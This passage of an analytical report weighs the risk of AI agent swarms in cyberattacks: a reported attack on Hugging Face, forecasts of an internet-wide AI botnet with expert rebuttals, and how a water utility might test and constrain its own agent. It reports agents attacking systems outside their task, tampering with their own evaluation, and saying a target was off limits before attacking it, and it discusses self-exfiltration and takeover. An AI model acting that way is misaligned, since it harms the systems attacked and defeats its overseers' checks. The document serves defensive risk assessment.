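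Salvaggio would probably accept much of this. He says that language lets a system read documentation, write to people and redirect itself because it can "mimic abstraction and reasoning", and that this mimicry does real harm. But an agent that reads the documentation and switches methods when one fails is showing what this report has called competence. Salvaggio is right that the threat doesn't need intelligence if the word means consciousness. The threat does need some competence, though, and how much depends on the target. The PHP attack needed a great deal, while logging in with factory passwords needs almost none.

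He fairly objects that calling this intelligence reveals little about the mechanism. His own explanation is that language is noisy, so each word opens up new directions, and running the code tests them. Noise can explain why an agent tries something different after a failure, but not why its next attempt is so often a better idea. To explain the improvement, we need to include the training that rewarded the model for recovering from its mistakes.

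### The forecast of an internet-wide botnet

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells such agents, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes its central passages. Amodei described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective" that went after systems unrelated to its task and interfered with its own evaluation. He argued that AI is improving at an accelerating rate, so he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet".

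A botnet is a large number of hijacked devices controlled remotely, such as the cameras infected by Mirai. Amodei estimated the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and thought it would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. His forecast is about what a swarm could do, and it covers March to September 2027, so nobody can check it yet.

Amodei concluded that the industry should slow down. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to giving outside safety evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised the same. In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote that serious risks from AI autonomy might not be far behind the cyber risks of models like Claude Mythos, and that governments' early actions were at least a year behind the technology.

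Security specialists were mostly unimpressed. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) collects several of their objections. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that Amodei's "is not a credible warning" because it includes no explanation of how the agents would break into so many systems, or how the botnet would survive or escape the police. A forecast with a poor argument can still come true, but this one gives governments little help in deciding which of those steps to block.

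Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who leads threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, criticizes a longer chain of reasoning. He says people assume that AI will be able to hack everything, therefore control everything, and therefore kill everyone. Each "therefore" needs its own argument. An intruder on a company's server can copy files or shut the server down, but the company's staff can disconnect it, restore their backups and carry on with paper and telephones. Salvaggio mentions an attack with an open-source agent on the European Commission's personnel servers that disrupted services for ten days, which is serious but falls far short of governing Europe.

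Hardware is another obstacle. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people couldn't simply unplug a frontier model, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, who used to work at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, answered that these models run on specialised machines, "functionally supercomputers", found almost only in data centres. He put the chance of Anthropic's most capable models extracting themselves and running in the wild at zero.

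Tait's point rules out Claude hiding on thousands of home computers. But "zero" is too strong, because an intruder can break into a data centre's systems or rent machines there with stolen money. More importantly, a botnet doesn't need a model on every device. The cameras could each run a small, ordinary program like Mirai while a few copies of the model sent them commands from elsewhere.

Those few copies would still need somewhere to run. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that this gives defenders "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company that sells access to a model can watch for attacks and cut off the attackers' access, and attackers who use open models must pay for computing. This is a good reason to expect AI botnets to be easier to disrupt than Mirai was. But the attackers who used ARTEX to steal access to models weren't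 paying for it, and a provider may take a while to notice that someone has stolen a customer's account.

The word "entire" makes the claim much harder to defend. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify calls taking over the whole internet nearly impossible because it consists of many separate networks and technologies. She thinks it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. The four botnets that American, German and Canadian authorities disrupted in March 2026 had infected more than 3 million devices in total, according to 字母榜, out of the billions online.

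But Amodei's damage figure doesn't depend on taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a swarm would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. The Binance theft cost about $6.3 billion, so 16 thefts of that size would cost about $100 billion. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti says that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. Both men work for companies that benefit when customers worry about attacks, but what they describe is much more plausible than the takeover Amodei wrote about, and he would have done better to forecast only the damage.

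Sabin also points out that the agents in July ran without OpenAI's safety classifiers, so a company's ordinary customers may not be able to do as much with a model. This is less reassuring about people who steal a model or run an open one, because they can leave the classifiers off too.

Later in the autumn, Amodei published a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who ..." and by the societies that govern it. He thinks the right choices can make those risks very small, and he wants laws that require risk assessments, testing and outside auditing. His position answers critics who accused AI companies of presenting disaster as inevitable. It is also close to that of Matt Hartman, a former American cybersecurity official who told Johnson that companies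 can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual behaviour. The essay doesn't supply the steps that Martin found missing. Mowshowitz has the opposite complaint, that Amodei asserts rather than argues that good management can make the risks acceptable.

### Two assessors with the same evidence

Imagine a water company asks two people how to protect itself from AI agents and whether to let an agent of its own install software updates. Both have read AISI's test results, Google's account of ARTEX and METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. One believes models only generate tokens, and the other believes they are minds.

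The first assessor tests the company's model by typing in questions. It gets half of them wrong, as the models of 2024 did, so the assessor sees no need to give it tools and leave it running for three days on a copy of the network. The assessor also doesn't ask which other systems the company's existing assistant can reach, since it only summarises maintenance reports. The assessor puts an old flaw in the billing software at the bottom of the repair list, believing that only a brilliant specialist could exploit it. But when the agent reports that it has installed an update, the assessor checks that it did.

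The second assessor thinks about agents roughly as Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) do when writing about the summer's events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They repeat a description of successive secret AI "civilizations" and tell of agents that debated, anointed leaders and sacrificed themselves. This assessor might interview the agent about its values and read its reasoning for signs of a conscience. In July many agents wrote that Hugging Face was off limits and then attacked it, so a good interview would prove very little. The assessor might also reject the most impressive models but approve a cheap one that seems too dim to want anything. Someone preparing for a superhuman adversary might conclude that ordinary precautions are pointless and leave the factory password on a pump controller, where a program could guess it within 64 tries.

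Both beliefs are caricatures, and the writers whose language they borrow are more careful. Salvaggio compares models to parrots but still finds the warnings about automated attacks plausible, and he wants companies held accountable for ignoring how unpredictable their agents are. Describing models as minds would have led people to expect, correctly, that agents would recruit one another and divide up the work. Either belief is harmless as a source of ideas about what to test, as long as people still run the tests.

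A third assessor might have no opinion on whether models have minds and ask only what the whole system does under measured conditions. She would first break the risk into parts, much as *Hacking with AI* (Messieh, 2024) divides the question by phase of attack and type of attacker. The water company's likely attackers include a criminal with ARTEX and a cheap model, so she would test that combination against a copy of the company's network, with the alarms on and the usual staff watching them. She would repeat the test with a stronger model and a budget many times larger, because the next attacker may have stolen access.

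She would also record the results separately for each weakness. An average success rate of 1% could mean that attacks occasionally succeed against every system, or that they always succeed against one system in a hundred. In the first case, the company should limit how many attempts anyone can make and respond faster to alarms. In the second, slowing the attacker down will hardly help, so the company should find the vulnerable system and fix it.

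She would set the permissions of the company's own agent according to what it could damage. It might install updates on office computers by itself but need a person's approval for anything connected to the pumps. Associated Press' *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) reports a similar recommendation from the head of a British intelligence agency, who urged developers to open their laboratories to testing and to keep people involved in all key decisions. A person can't approve 27 operations every 23 seconds, so someone has to decide in advance which decisions are key.

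The company would also have to count the harm its defences cause. Salvaggio thinks engineers rushing to fix weaknesses, rather than attackers, caused most of the recent outages. A treatment plant shutdown does the same harm whether an update or an attacker causes it.

Measurement can also miss rare behavior. Suppose the third assessor runs the company's agent 300 times and it never leaves the systems it is supposed to work on. If it did so in 1% of runs on average, she would have had a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so the true rate is probably lower. But she can't tell from this test whether the rate is zero or one in a thousand. At one in a thousand, a company that runs the agent 10,000 times a year would see it happen about ten times.

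The 300 runs also cover only the conditions she tested. OpenAI's models broke into outside systems far less often with its customers' harness and instructions, and many of the agents that broke out in July were working on exercises that seemed impossible. So she should include some impossible updates in the tests, and make sure the agent's account can't reach the pumps even if the agent passes.
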